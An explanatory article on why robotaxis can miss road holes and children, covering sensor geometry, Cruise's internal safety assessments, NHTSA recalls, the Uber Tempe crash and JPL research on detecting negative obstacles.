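# Why robotaxis can miss large road holes and small children, and how operators test for it

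## How does a robotaxi decide that the road ahead is clear?

A robotaxi carries paying passengers and drives itself, with no human responsible for watching the road. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs the largest service in the United States. Its cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Amazon's Zoox and Tesla run smaller services, as did General Motors' Cruise, which has closed. In November 2023 the news site The Intercept reported, based on internal Cruise documents, that Cruise's cars struggled to detect large holes in the road and, in some situations, to recognise children.

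Both weaknesses involve perception, the software that turns sensor data into a description of the road, the objects on it and their motion. Many times a second, this software infers from partial measurements whether the road is clear, because no sensor on the car measures that directly. A mistake at any of several steps can leave the car driving towards a hazard.

### What the sensors measure

A robotaxi is travelling at 40 mph along a city street, and there is something in its lane 60 m ahead. Most robotaxis carry three kinds of sensor that might detect it.

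Cameras record colour and texture, which the software needs to read signs and traffic lights and to tell a plastic bag from a rock. A single camera image contains no distances, so the software has to estimate them from apparent size, perspective or a second view. Darkness, glare, and any raindrops, dirt or ice on the lens degrade the image.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance from the time each reflection takes to return. A pulse that returns after 0.4 microseconds has travelled 120 m in total, so the surface it hit is 60 m away. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works at night. Its measurements form a point cloud, a set of separate points arranged in horizontal rows called scan lines. The angle between rows limits how small an object the lidar can resolve. If the rows were half a degree apart, the vertical gap between them at 60 m would be about half a metre, and a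 low object could lie in that gap. Heavy spray and very reflective road signs can also distort the point cloud.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's distance from the echo's delay. The shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is moving towards or away from the car. Radar keeps working in rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view, but its picture is coarse. Radio waves are far longer than light waves, so a radar small enough to fit on a car cannot separate neighbouring directions as finely as a lidar can, and a small object may merge with a larger one beside it.

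Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views up to 500 m from the car (Waymo, 2024). The Ojai, the model in which Waymo introduced this system to public riders in 2026, has the same number of each sensor, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. The cameras have 17-megapixel sensors and cleaning systems, and short-range lidars supply accurate distances to match the camera images close to the car (Waymo, 2026). The 500 m figure is how far the sensors reach, but the distance at which they can pick out a particular object depends on its size and visibility.

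Some operators rely mainly on cameras. Fortune (2025) described Tesla's cars as using only video cameras, and quoted Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, calling lidar and radar "an additional safety net".

### From measurements to a path

A robotaxi usually has a plan before its sensors contribute anything. Waymo's cars carry a detailed map, which the company treats as another input alongside the sensors. Uber's 2018 test cars used a mapped route as their initial plan and changed it when the software detected a conflict. A car with this kind of system keeps driving unless something in its data indicates a conflict.

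The software first has to separate the ground from whatever stands on it. One common method compares the heights of neighbouring lidar points. A gentle change in height suggests road, and an abrupt one suggests the foot of an object. Lodhi and Hertzberg (2026), in *GSeg3D*, warn that existing methods are often too imprecise for safety-critical driving and so produce false detections. Distance makes the task harder because lidar points are sparser farther from the car. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ACZ-GSeg*, identify these sparse points and undulating ground as causes of error. Because real roads are uneven, a low height threshold makes the software mistake bumps for obstacles. A high threshold removes those false detections but makes the software mistake real obstacles for ground, a problem that *A Fast Point Cloud Ground Segmentation Approach* (2020) describes as serious for one widely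 used type of method.

Detection, the step of noticing that something is there, works on what remains. It can fail because the sensors collected too little data. A lidar scan can miss a small obstacle completely, so the system in *LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation* (2020) also uses lidar data from earlier moments. That work used a lidar with only 16 scan lines, far fewer than many self-driving cars have, and the problem is milder on a lidar with more scan lines.

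Robotaxis have had trouble with thin and diffuse hazards on real streets. Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, with no injuries. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the software's response. It gave no further cause, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 16 were detection failures. In June 2026 an empty Zoox car drove into an active fire scene through heavy smoke, then braked hard and stopped. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox told NHTSA that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke in some situations, but left the field for the cause blank. Both companies formally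 reported a safety defect, and the remedy in each case was new software.

Next the software decides what the object is (classification) and follows it from one moment to the next (tracking). Both steps went wrong in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a human operator on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle, then changed the label several times (Fortune, 2019). After each change it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict a path, which discarded the evidence that she was crossing the road. It treated an object labelled "other"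 as stationary, and it could assume that one newly labelled a bicycle would travel along the lane with the traffic. The NTSB named the distracted operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

Prediction can also fail when the label is right. On 11 December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed that way would move. Both cars ran the same software, and two human drivers would be less likely to make the same mistake.

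Last, the car chooses a path. In May 2024 another Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley. The software had detected the pole but treated it as something that would do little harm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this could happen when the perception software gave a pole a low "damage score", the map showed no hard road edge beside it, the pole stood in the intended path and nothing else nearby gave the car reason to steer away. A car can also respond correctly at first and then make a wrong decision. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars had stopped for a school bus, or were stopping for one, and then moved on while its lights were still flashing.

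Current systems handle these steps largely with neural networks instead of a chain of separate hand-written programs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other learned features, a second that interprets unusual scenes from camera images, and a third that uses both to predict how other road users will move and to generate paths. A separate layer then checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, favour a single large network trained on the whole task. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the contrast is smaller than the companies' marketing suggests, since Waymo also trains its networks together. But Waymo's engineers can inspect the list of objects its first network produces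 and see whether anything is missing, which is harder when a single network goes from images to steering.

### "No object reported" and "road surface confirmed"

An empty list of objects can mean either that the sensors measured the road surface and found it where it should be, or that they got no measurements from that stretch of road.

The mapping method in *Collaborative Grid Mapping for Moving Object Tracking Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes free, occupied and unknown space. It treats a lidar point on the ground as evidence that the space is free, and a point above the ground as evidence that something occupies it. A patch that no laser pulse has reached is unknown. Software that only checks whether it has detected an object will treat an unknown patch the same as one confirmed to be free.

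The shortcut does little harm for positive obstacles, which are hazards that stand above the road. A person in plain view 30 m ahead reflects many laser pulses, so the absence of such reflections is good evidence that nobody is standing there. With a negative obstacle, such as a pit or trench, pulses aimed at the missing surface pass over the near edge. The few that return come from a strip of the far wall, because a hole fills only a very small angle when viewed from a distance. Much of the hole therefore appears in the data as a gap. A detector built to find things that stick up finds little there, and when it detects nothing, its output is the same as it would be for sound asphalt.

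A robotaxi that treated every unmeasured patch as blocked would hardly move, because there are unmeasured patches everywhere, such as behind parked cars, beyond the crest of a hill and between scan lines far ahead. So the software has to assume what is in many of these gaps, based on the surrounding surface or the map. But a map made last month still shows a road where a crew dug a trench this morning.

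Outsiders cannot easily judge how well current robotaxis avoid this problem. Understanding AI lists the road surface among the elements that Waymo's fusion network identifies, which suggests that the software represents the surface explicitly. Neither that account nor Waymo's own description explains how the software treats a patch with no measurements. The separate checking layer may not help much. Waymo says such checks are possible because the network explicitly outputs objects, their attributes and the elements of the road layout. If a hole appears in none of these outputs, a check that relies on them cannot detect that the path crosses it.

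### Missed hazards and false alarms

A detector typically gives each possible object a score, and engineers choose the score above which the car reacts. Lowering that threshold reduces the miss rate, the share of real objects that the detector fails to report, but also makes the car react to more shadows, puffs of exhaust and stray reflections.

Because real emergencies are rare, even a very good detector can produce more false alarms than true ones. If the software checks the road ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks in an hour of driving. If it wrongly reports an obstacle once in 10,000 checks, the car would brake for nothing three or four times an hour.

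Such braking injures people. NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that hard braking by Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a person outside a vehicle, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, and three caused an injury. Zoox accepted that its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked harder than necessary. The regulator also examined 7,632 reports of hard braking by Cruise's cars and linked them to ten crashes and four injuries, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*. Some of those 7,632 stops were presumably justified rather than false alarms. Cruise told NHTSA that it disagreed with the agency's conclusion and said it filed a recall to close the case.

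Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the system check a hazard again before it reacts, but this delays the reaction. Uber's test system used a drastic version of this delay. When it calculated that only emergency braking would prevent a collision, it suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay out of concern about false alarms. After the crash, it changed the system so that the car would also brake to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

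### The distance needed to stop

How much a delay matters depends on speed. To stop short of a hazard, a car has to recognise it at a distance of at least

R = v²/(2μg) + vT + B

where R is the required distance in metres, v is the car's speed in metres per second, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²), T is the total reaction time in seconds, from the first usable measurement to the moment the brakes act, and B is a safety margin in metres. The first term is the distance the car covers while braking, and the second is the distance it covers before braking starts. With μ = 0.7, T = 0.5 s and B = 2 m, the formula gives these values:

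| Speed | Braking | Reaction | Margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 9.1 m | 5.6 m | 2 m | about 17 m |
| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 23.3 m | 8.9 m | 2 m | about 34 m |

The braking term grows with the square of speed, so a 60 per cent increase in speed doubles the total. A friction coefficient of 0.7 gives a deceleration of about 6.9 m/s², close to the 7 m/s² at which Uber capped automatic braking. Police in Tempe calculated that the Uber car could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that dry road. Rain or ice reduces friction and lengthens the distance.

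Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 1.8 m to the stopping distance at 40 mph, and a one-second delay like Uber's would raise the total from 34 m to about 52 m. In Tempe, the car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg roughly 110 m away. It needed about 40 m to stop, according to the formula. The sensors detected her early enough, but the software lost that time because it kept changing her label and losing track of her. Waymo's sensors reach up to 500 m, so at city speeds its cars have plenty of room to stop for a large object in plain view. The hard cases are hazards that give the sensors usable evidence only at the last moment, because they are small, hidden or below the road surface.

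An operator can also shorten the required distance by restricting where and how its cars drive. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, hours, speeds and weather in which an operator allows its cars to drive themselves. Uber's ODD in Tempe covered mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. Waymo is widening its ODD, and says in *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) that its newest system will let it serve snowier cities. Operators can also use restrictions temporarily. After the smoke incident of June 2026, Zoox tightened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires until the new software was ready. An operator can similarly close a street with an open trench to its fleet once someone has reported the trench.

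## What did Cruise's internal documents say about holes and children?

Cruise's driverless cars were already off the road when The Intercept published its report on 6 November 2023. One of them had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in early October. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, citing an "unreasonable risk to public safety". Cruise then grounded its driverless fleet everywhere, as Hull and Welch reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (2023). The Intercept's article was about two other problems, which Cruise's staff had described in internal safety assessments while the cars were still carrying passengers.

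### Pits

According to The Intercept, Cruise had known for more than a year that its cars struggled to detect large holes. Its staff had estimated that, with the fleet's size at the time, a car would enter an empty pit about once a year and a pit with people in it about once every four years.

The Intercept also described a video in which a Cruise car drove up to a pit with workers inside and cones around it. The sensors could have detected the cones even if they measured little of the hole. The video does not show whether the software missed the cones or recognized them and chose a bad path anyway.

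Cruise's estimates are for the whole fleet, so they grow with the number of cars. If each car enters r pits a year on average, a fleet of N cars enters N × r. The table compares Cruise's fleet with one ten times larger, assuming the same software, the same kind of streets and the same distance driven per car.

| Fleet | Pit | Expected entries per year | Average interval | Chance of at least one in a year |
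|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's own | Empty | 1 | 1 year | 63% |
| Cruise's own | Occupied | 0.25 | 4 years | 22% |
| Ten times larger | Empty | 10 | about 5 weeks | over 99.9% |
| Ten times larger | Occupied | 2.5 | about 5 months | 92% |

Only the expected entries and intervals for Cruise's own fleet come from its documents, and the other figures are calculated. The last column uses the formula 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of entries per year, and treats entries as independent. Real entries might come in clusters, as with the two Waymo cars in Phoenix, because every car runs the same software. But an operator that learns of a pit from one car can close the street to the others, in which case entries would grow more slowly than the fleet.

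The risk looks tiny for a single car. A federal investigation that began in October 2023 covered 594 Cruise vehicles, according to Fortune (2023). If Cruise based its estimates on a fleet of about that size, one car would enter an occupied pit about once in 2,400 years of service. A test fleet of 50 cars could drive for decades without such an accident, so a clean record from a small fleet is weak evidence that its cars can avoid occupied pits.

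Outsiders cannot judge how accurate the estimates were without knowing how often Cruise's cars passed open pits, how many of those pits the software missed, and how often cones or a worker's signal would have stopped the car in time. The press accounts do not give those numbers.

### Children

Cruise's staff used "small VRU" to mean a child. VRU stands for vulnerable road user, a person outside a vehicle. The staff noted the "lack of a high-precision Small VRU classifier" in passages that Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* reprinted from The Intercept. Precision here is the share of people labelled as children who really are children. If it is low, a car that takes extra care around every supposed child will slow down for many adults, but a stricter classifier will miss more real children.

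Cruise wanted the label because children can behave less predictably than adults, and a car that identifies a nearby child can slow down early. One assessment warned that "Cruise AVs may not exercise additional care around children". The company was also concerned that its cars might drive too fast at crosswalks or near children, according to Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* (2023), a reprint from the financial news site TheStreet.

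Cruise also had little data. "We have low exposure to small VRUs [vulnerable road users]," its staff wrote, "so very few events to estimate risk from." Engineers need examples of children to train a classifier and further examples to measure how often it fails.

The Intercept reported that Cruise had workers label children by hand. Such labels can serve as training examples and help a company count how often its cars encounter children, but they are little use during an encounter. At 25 mph, a car covers its 17 m stopping distance in about a second and a half, which is probably too little time for a remote worker to look at an image, label it and send the answer back.

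The article described three test results. They are evidence of different things:

- After one simulation, Cruise's staff wrote that they could not "rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child". The wording suggests that they were replaying a real encounter to find out what the car would have done without human help, but the press accounts do not confirm this. The result means that a collision was possible in that situation. It gives no indication of how often such situations arise.
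- In simulation, the cars missed children more often after engineers had tried to fix the problem. A change to a neural network can improve its results in some situations and worsen them in others, which may be what happened here. The engineers may also have made the tests harder.
- In a test with a real car, the software detected a toddler-sized dummy, but the car still hit it with its side mirror at 28 mph. The car had noticed the dummy, so a better detector would not necessarily have prevented the collision. The software may have misjudged the dummy's position or the car's width, or left too small a gap.

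### Cruise's answers

Cruise spokesperson Erik Moser told TheStreet that the article misrepresented the company's practices, and that there was "a really big, important distinction between detecting and classification". He said the cars had always detected children and would avoid anything they detected, even before working out what it was. Cruise similarly told The Intercept that its software had detected children but had not classified them as children.

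A car that labels a child an adult is still designed to avoid hitting the child, whereas a car that fails to detect the child may not react at all. Some of the coverage lost this distinction. Engadget's *Cruise lays off half its staff after GM sunsets robotaxi program* later described the software as having "repeatedly failed to recognize children", without mentioning that the published evidence came from assessments and tests.

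But the distinction does not address the warning in Cruise's own assessment. Its staff were worried that the cars would take no more care around children than around adults. It may be reasonable to pass an adult on the pavement at a speed that is safe if the person stays there. But a child of five may run into the road, and the car may be too close to stop. Cruise said in a statement that its cars had always taken appropriate caution around pedestrians, "especially child pedestrians". That is hard to reconcile with the missing classifier, unless the cars were cautious enough around every pedestrian to allow for a child.

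Cruise also acknowledged that its software could lose track of children, but told The Intercept that it had seen the problem only in testing and had fixed it. Moser's distinction between detection and classification does not cover this problem, because it was a failure of tracking. Faulty tracking also contributed to the Uber crash in Tempe.

Moser replied that the car in the dummy test had been moving faster than Cruise allowed on any road. Blue Mountain Eagle gives no figure for that limit. If he was right, the test is weaker evidence about the service passengers were using, although 28 mph is an ordinary speed for city traffic. Moser said Cruise had made fixes for every scenario in the article. The company told TheStreet that it could not share its internal data on the tests, so nobody outside Cruise could check whether the fixes worked.

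His assurance that the cars had no trouble detecting obstructions is less useful for pits, which do not stand above the road.

Cruise told The Intercept that it estimated the risk at one collision with a child per 300 million miles. It said none had occurred on the road, but its cars had driven far too few miles for that record to confirm the estimate. By Cruise's own numbers, a car was probably more likely to enter a pit with workers in it than to hit a child. For 594 cars to hit one child every four years at the estimated rate, each would have to drive about 126,000 miles a year, or roughly 350 miles every day, and few cars in city traffic drive that far. The comparison with the pit estimates is rough, because the company may have used different methods for the two risks.

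### Fewer cars by day, and no safety drivers

The Intercept's article also reported that Cruise had reduced the number of cars it ran in the daytime. Children are on the streets more often by day, so this would lower the risk to them even if the software stayed the same. It would also give Cruise fewer recordings of children, and it already had too few.

The publicly documented fleet reduction of August 2023 had a different cause. After a Cruise car collided with a fire truck in San Francisco, the DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. The request concerned that crash and Cruise's recent safety record in general, and did not mention children, though the lower daytime limit may still have protected them.

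Critics argued that Cruise should have kept safety drivers, employees who sit at the wheel ready to take over, while its cars had known problems with pits and children. Safety drivers would be especially useful for these hazards because an attentive person can easily see a large pit with cones around it and can tell a toddler from an adult. They are an imperfect safeguard, though, as the distracted operator in Tempe showed.

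Cruise's defence was that its driverless service was already safer than human driving. By its own comparison, its cars had 54 per cent fewer collisions than a human benchmark over their first million driverless miles, and 73 per cent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. Even if the comparison was accurate, the cars could have had fewer collisions overall and still handled holes or children badly, because most collisions involve neither.

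Michael DeKort, an engineer whom TheStreet had interviewed two months earlier, was more pessimistic about the whole technology. He argued that it would always take too much time and money, and too many lives, for a system to experience every rare situation often enough to learn it. His objection does not fully apply to the pits, because Cruise had identified that hazard and estimated its frequency without waiting for a series of accidents. The safety engineer Philip Koopman recommends a similar approach, arguing that developers should list hazards in advance. The critics objected to the company's decision to keep running the cars without safety drivers.

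### The investigation and the end of the service

NHTSA had opened its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians three weeks before the article appeared. One of the videos that prompted it shows a Cruise car narrowly avoiding four people in a crosswalk, two of them small children, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Moser had said that nothing in The Intercept's report came from experience on the road. The video does not contradict him, because it was not part of the documents, but it is evidence of a close encounter with children on a public street. The cause is unknown. The software may have failed to detect the group, or it may have detected all four people and misjudged when to stop.

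On 27 November, NHTSA asked Cruise for far more detail in *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023). It requested documents on the software's ability to identify children, pedestrians who had fallen and people in unusual clothing, and to predict what they would do. It also asked whether the software had detected and classified everyone correctly throughout each close encounter and, if not, why. The answers would have resolved much of the dispute between Cruise and The Intercept.

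NHTSA's published conclusion does not settle the question. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, a category that includes near misses. Five of these were collisions, and three caused an injury. In all five, the car took avoiding action but could not prevent the impact, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the case. The summary does not give the pedestrians' ages or cover pits, which were outside the scope of the investigation. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 because Cruise had stopped operating and had already filed a safety recall covering 950 vehicles. That recall, dated the day after The Intercept's article, dealt with what a car does after a collision and did not address the recognition of children.

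Cruise's driverless taxi service never recovered. The company resumed limited driving with humans at the wheel, but in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi work. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year. Its announcement did not mention pits, children or the suspension. Cruise then laid off about half its staff, and some remaining employees moved to work on Super Cruise, GM's driver-assistance system.

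GM is still developing driverless cars. In June 2026, its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said the company's privately owned autonomous cars would start on highways and eventually be able to work as robotaxis (Popa, *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*, 2026). On city streets, those cars will also have to handle open trenches and small children.

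## Why is a hole harder to detect than an object of the same size?

Even a pit large enough to hold workers, like some in Cruise's documents, can be hard to detect. A sensor on a car's roof views the road at a very shallow angle, so it can measure only a strip of the pit's far wall. As the distance grows, that strip shrinks much faster than the apparent size of an object as large as the pit.

### The geometry

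Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) worked out the difference while developing off-road robots. Suppose a sensor sits at height H above a flat road, and an object of height h stands at distance R. A line from the sensor to the object's foot slopes down at an angle of about H/R, measured in radians. A line to its top slopes down at about (H − h)/R. The object fills the angle between the two lines:

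θ(object) ≈ h/R

Now replace the object with a hole whose near edge is at distance R and whose length in the direction of travel is w. The lowest line of sight into the hole grazes the near edge, at an angle of about H/R. The highest meets the top of the far wall, at about H/(R + w). The hole fills the angle between them:

θ(hole) ≈ H/R − H/(R + w) = Hw/(R(R + w))

A hole that is short compared with its distance fills an angle of about Hw/R², where H is the sensor's height above the road, w is the hole's length along the road, and R is the distance to its near edge. Doubling the distance cuts the hole's angle to about a quarter, but only halves the angle of an object standing on the road. If the object is as tall as the hole is long, it fills an angle (R + w)/H times as large. For example, with a sensor 2 m above the road, an object 2 m high at 34 m fills 18 times the angle of a hole 2 m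 long at the same distance.

The same triangle determines how far down the far wall the sensor can measure. The line of sight that grazes the near edge falls by H/R for every metre it travels, so after crossing the hole it meets the far wall at a depth of Hw/R. The near edge hides everything below that point.

The table applies these formulas to a pit 2 m long and a roof lidar 2 m above the road with scan lines 0.2° apart. The distances are stopping distances, assuming the same friction and reaction time as before.

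| Speed | Stopping distance | Angle of the pit | Scan lines on the pit | Visible part of far wall | Scan lines on a box 0.5 m high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 17 m | 0.71° | about 3 | 24 cm | about 8 |
| 40 mph | 34 m | 0.19° | about 1 | 12 cm | about 4 |
| 65 mph | 78 m | 0.04° | usually none | 5 cm | about 2 |

The box is a quarter as high as the pit is long, but at 34 m more than four times as many scan lines hit it. At that distance the pit spans slightly less than the angle between two neighbouring scan lines, so a scan occasionally misses it completely. About six lines would hit a 70 cm traffic cone at the pit's edge, which is one reason cones and fences matter.

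The lidar in this example is realistic. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the roof lidar used for the Waymo Open Dataset, a set of recordings that Waymo released for research. It sat 2.18 m above the ground and had 64 lasers spread over about 20°, an average of roughly 0.3° between lines. Newer lidars may have lines that are closer together.

The difference between detecting objects and holes grows with speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and the angle a hole takes up in the sensor's view shrinks with roughly the square of distance. At high speed, the resolution needed to detect a hole in time therefore grows with the fourth power of speed. If a car doubles its speed, it needs a sensor with four times the resolution to detect the same object and 16 times the resolution to detect the same hole. The effect is smaller in a city,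 where reaction time and the safety margin account for much of the stopping distance. Between 25 and 40 mph, the pit's angle at the stopping distance shrinks by a factor of 3.8, compared with 6.6 under the fourth-power rule.

### A gap followed by a wall

On an intact road, each scan line lands a little farther away than the one below it. At a hole, the measured distance jumps from the near edge to the far wall. The next few lines hit higher points on that wall, at almost the same distance.

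JPL's detectors searched depth images for this pattern. One detector checked the size of the gap, the height and steepness of the rise beyond it, and the angle from the near edge down to the lowest visible point on the far wall. If all of these fitted a hole, it marked the edge of the gap as a potential hole. It could not confirm the hole because the visible strip of wall gives only a minimum depth.

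The software needs at least two lines to land on the far wall to measure how steep it is. In the example at 34 m, usually only one does, and the slope from the last point on the road down to that line is at most 3.4°. The ground-separation method that Bansal and colleagues analysed counts a change in slope as an object only above 10°, so software with that setting would usually treat the point on the far wall as more road. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports that the standard ground filter in Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, also relies on slope and height thresholds. The paper lists holes, trenches and drop-offs among the hazards that software for judging off-road terrain should detect.

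Even one scan line would place about two dozen points inside a pit 2 m wide at 34 m, since neighbouring points on a line in the Waymo dataset were 0.136° apart. They would all land on the far wall, up to 2 m farther away than they would on intact road. Software could compare these points with those on either side, but a shallow dip in the road produces a similar reading. The laser pulses arrive at such a low angle that lowering the surface by 6 cm makes them land about 1 m farther away. If the car braked for every such reading, it would stop for drains and worn asphalt.

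A gap in the sensor data can also have causes other than a hole. JPL's engineers knew that hill crests caused trouble for hole-detection software. Some surfaces return too little light to register. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists dark and absorptive materials as a cause of missing lidar measurements, and water can leave a similar gap.

One way to resolve the ambiguity is to move closer. *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (Hines, Stepanas and colleagues, 2020) describes software for robots that competed in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US contest for exploring underground spaces. The software divides the area around the robot into 10 cm cubes and labels each one occupied, free or unobserved. Where a free cube lies directly above an unobserved one, and the software has found no real surface in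 that column, it assumes a "virtual surface", which is the gentlest slope that the measurements allow.

As the robot approaches, its lidar reaches farther down behind the edge. Either the lidar measures a real ramp, or the virtual surface gets steeper until the software marks it as impassable. In one cave test, the planned path initially led over a cliff, and the software marked the drop as impassable only when the robot was near it. Hines and colleagues concluded that a robot cannot confirm a hole until it is close and its downward view is steep enough.

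That works for a slow robot, but a robotaxi travelling at 25 mph has to decide at least 17 m from the hole. In the example, the floor of a pit 1 m deep comes into view only when the lidar is 4 m from the near edge.

The car may not need to know a hole's full depth, because a sharp drop of 12 cm across the lane is reason enough to slow down or steer around it. The harder task is detecting the drop from a distance.

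### JPL's experiments with trenches

In November 1997, JPL and its partners used pairs of cameras to record rocks and ditches at Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army test site. Software can calculate distance from the slight difference between the two cameras' views. The daylight cameras with the narrower view detected a rock 28 cm high from 27 m away. They could detect a ditch only from 11 m or closer, even though its width, 61 cm, was more than twice the rock's height.

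The engineers estimated that their planned vehicle would need about 18 m to stop from 20 mph off-road. The detection distance was comfortably longer than that for the rock but too short for the ditch. The ditch's detection distance left just enough room to steer around a narrow obstacle, which takes less room than stopping.

To eliminate false alarms on 100 images of a flat dirt road, the engineers set the detector to ignore objects less than about 15 cm high and holes less than about 51 cm wide. They had not yet tested it on bumpier ground, where they expected more difficulty.

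JPL found from a larger set of images taken at the same site that a hole had to fill at least six pixels from top to bottom to be detected reliably. Under this rule, a camera 1 m above the ground would detect a trench 0.6 m wide from about 6 m away, so a vehicle could drive no faster than about 13 mph and still stop in time. The engineers considered even these figures optimistic, because the trenches had vertical walls and lay in level ground with very little vegetation.

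Lidar may need fewer than six lines to detect a hole, because it measures each point separately. The six-pixel rule came from camera software that compared patches of image seven pixels high. If the lidar in the earlier example did need six lines, it would detect the 2 m pit from about 13 m, too late to stop from 25 mph.

JPL then tried detecting holes by their warmth at night, which doesn't require seeing far into them. Open ground radiates heat to the whole night sky. A trench wall faces partly the sky and partly the opposite wall, so it radiates away only about half as much heat, and wind cools it less. The inside of a trench should therefore stay warmer than the surrounding ground through the night.

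To check this, the team took thermal images of a 53 cm wide trench from four directions every hour for a day. From 9 pm to 6 am, the inside of the trench looked warmer than its surroundings from all four directions. During the day it could look warmer or cooler, depending on the sun's position and sky conditions.

Software that combined the thermal images with simple geometric checks detected the trench reliably from 6.1 m in all but one of the night-time images. Under the six-pixel rule, the predicted range using distance data from the same camera was only 4.2 m. The 45 per cent gain JPL reported matches the ratio of these two figures, so it appears to compare a measured distance with a predicted one. Three images in a set of 96 had false alarms, all on warm wheel tracks.

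The method also found a foxhole that lidar and stereo cameras had missed. The stereo data showed a gap at the hole but no measurable far wall. But rain had soaked the hole earlier, and at 10 pm it was no warmer than the surrounding ground. The temperature difference appeared only by the next morning.

Rankin and Matthies (2009), in *Using Thermal Radiation in Detection of Negative Obstacles*, suggested that detecting holes by their thermal radiation could also help human drivers, because some cars already had infrared cameras for night driving. But JPL had tested the technique on holes in natural ground. Asphalt and concrete store heat from the day, and streets contain warm drains and manhole covers, so the thermal contrast and the number of false alarms could be quite different in a city.

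All of these distances come from off-road tests with cameras of much lower resolution than a modern robotaxi's. The geometry behind them still applies, but they cannot be used to estimate how far away a Waymo car detects a trench.

### Would better sensors solve the problem?

A finer lidar would help, but one four times as fine detects the same hole from only about twice as far away, because the angle a hole spans shrinks with the square of distance. If the scan lines in the example were 0.05° apart instead of 0.2°, about 14 would land on the pit at 17 m and three or four at 34 m. That could be enough to measure a steep far wall at ordinary city speeds. At 78 m, an average of fewer than one line per scan would still land on the pit.

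Software can also combine several scans. At 40 mph, a lidar that scans ten times a second moves 1.8 m between scans, so its lines land in slightly different places each time. Between 50 m and 34 m from the pit, the coarser lidar would place five or six lines on the far wall in total. To combine them, the software must correct for how the car tilted between scans. An error of 0.2° in that tilt shifts a point 34 m away by 12 cm vertically, as much as the height of the visible part of the wall.

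Stereo cameras produce many more distance measurements than lidar, but each one is less precise. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the number at up to 50 million a second, 10 to 50 times as many as a high-end lidar, and argues that this lets a car detect small objects at extreme range. Bansal and colleagues note that stereo errors grow with the square of distance, whereas lidar errors grow only in proportion to it. A stereo error of 10 cm at 10 m would be about 1.2 m at 34 m. The distances inside the example pit differ from those of intact road by at most 2 m, so an error that large could hide much of the difference.

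Software can detect the pit in an ordinary camera image without measuring distances precisely. If each pixel covered 0.01°, the pit would be about 19 pixels high at 34 m, easily enough to detect a dark band across the lane. It is harder to tell whether that band is a hole, a shadow, a wet patch or new asphalt. Human drivers have the same problem and often rely on clues in the surroundings, such as a broken edge or a heap of soil beside the road.

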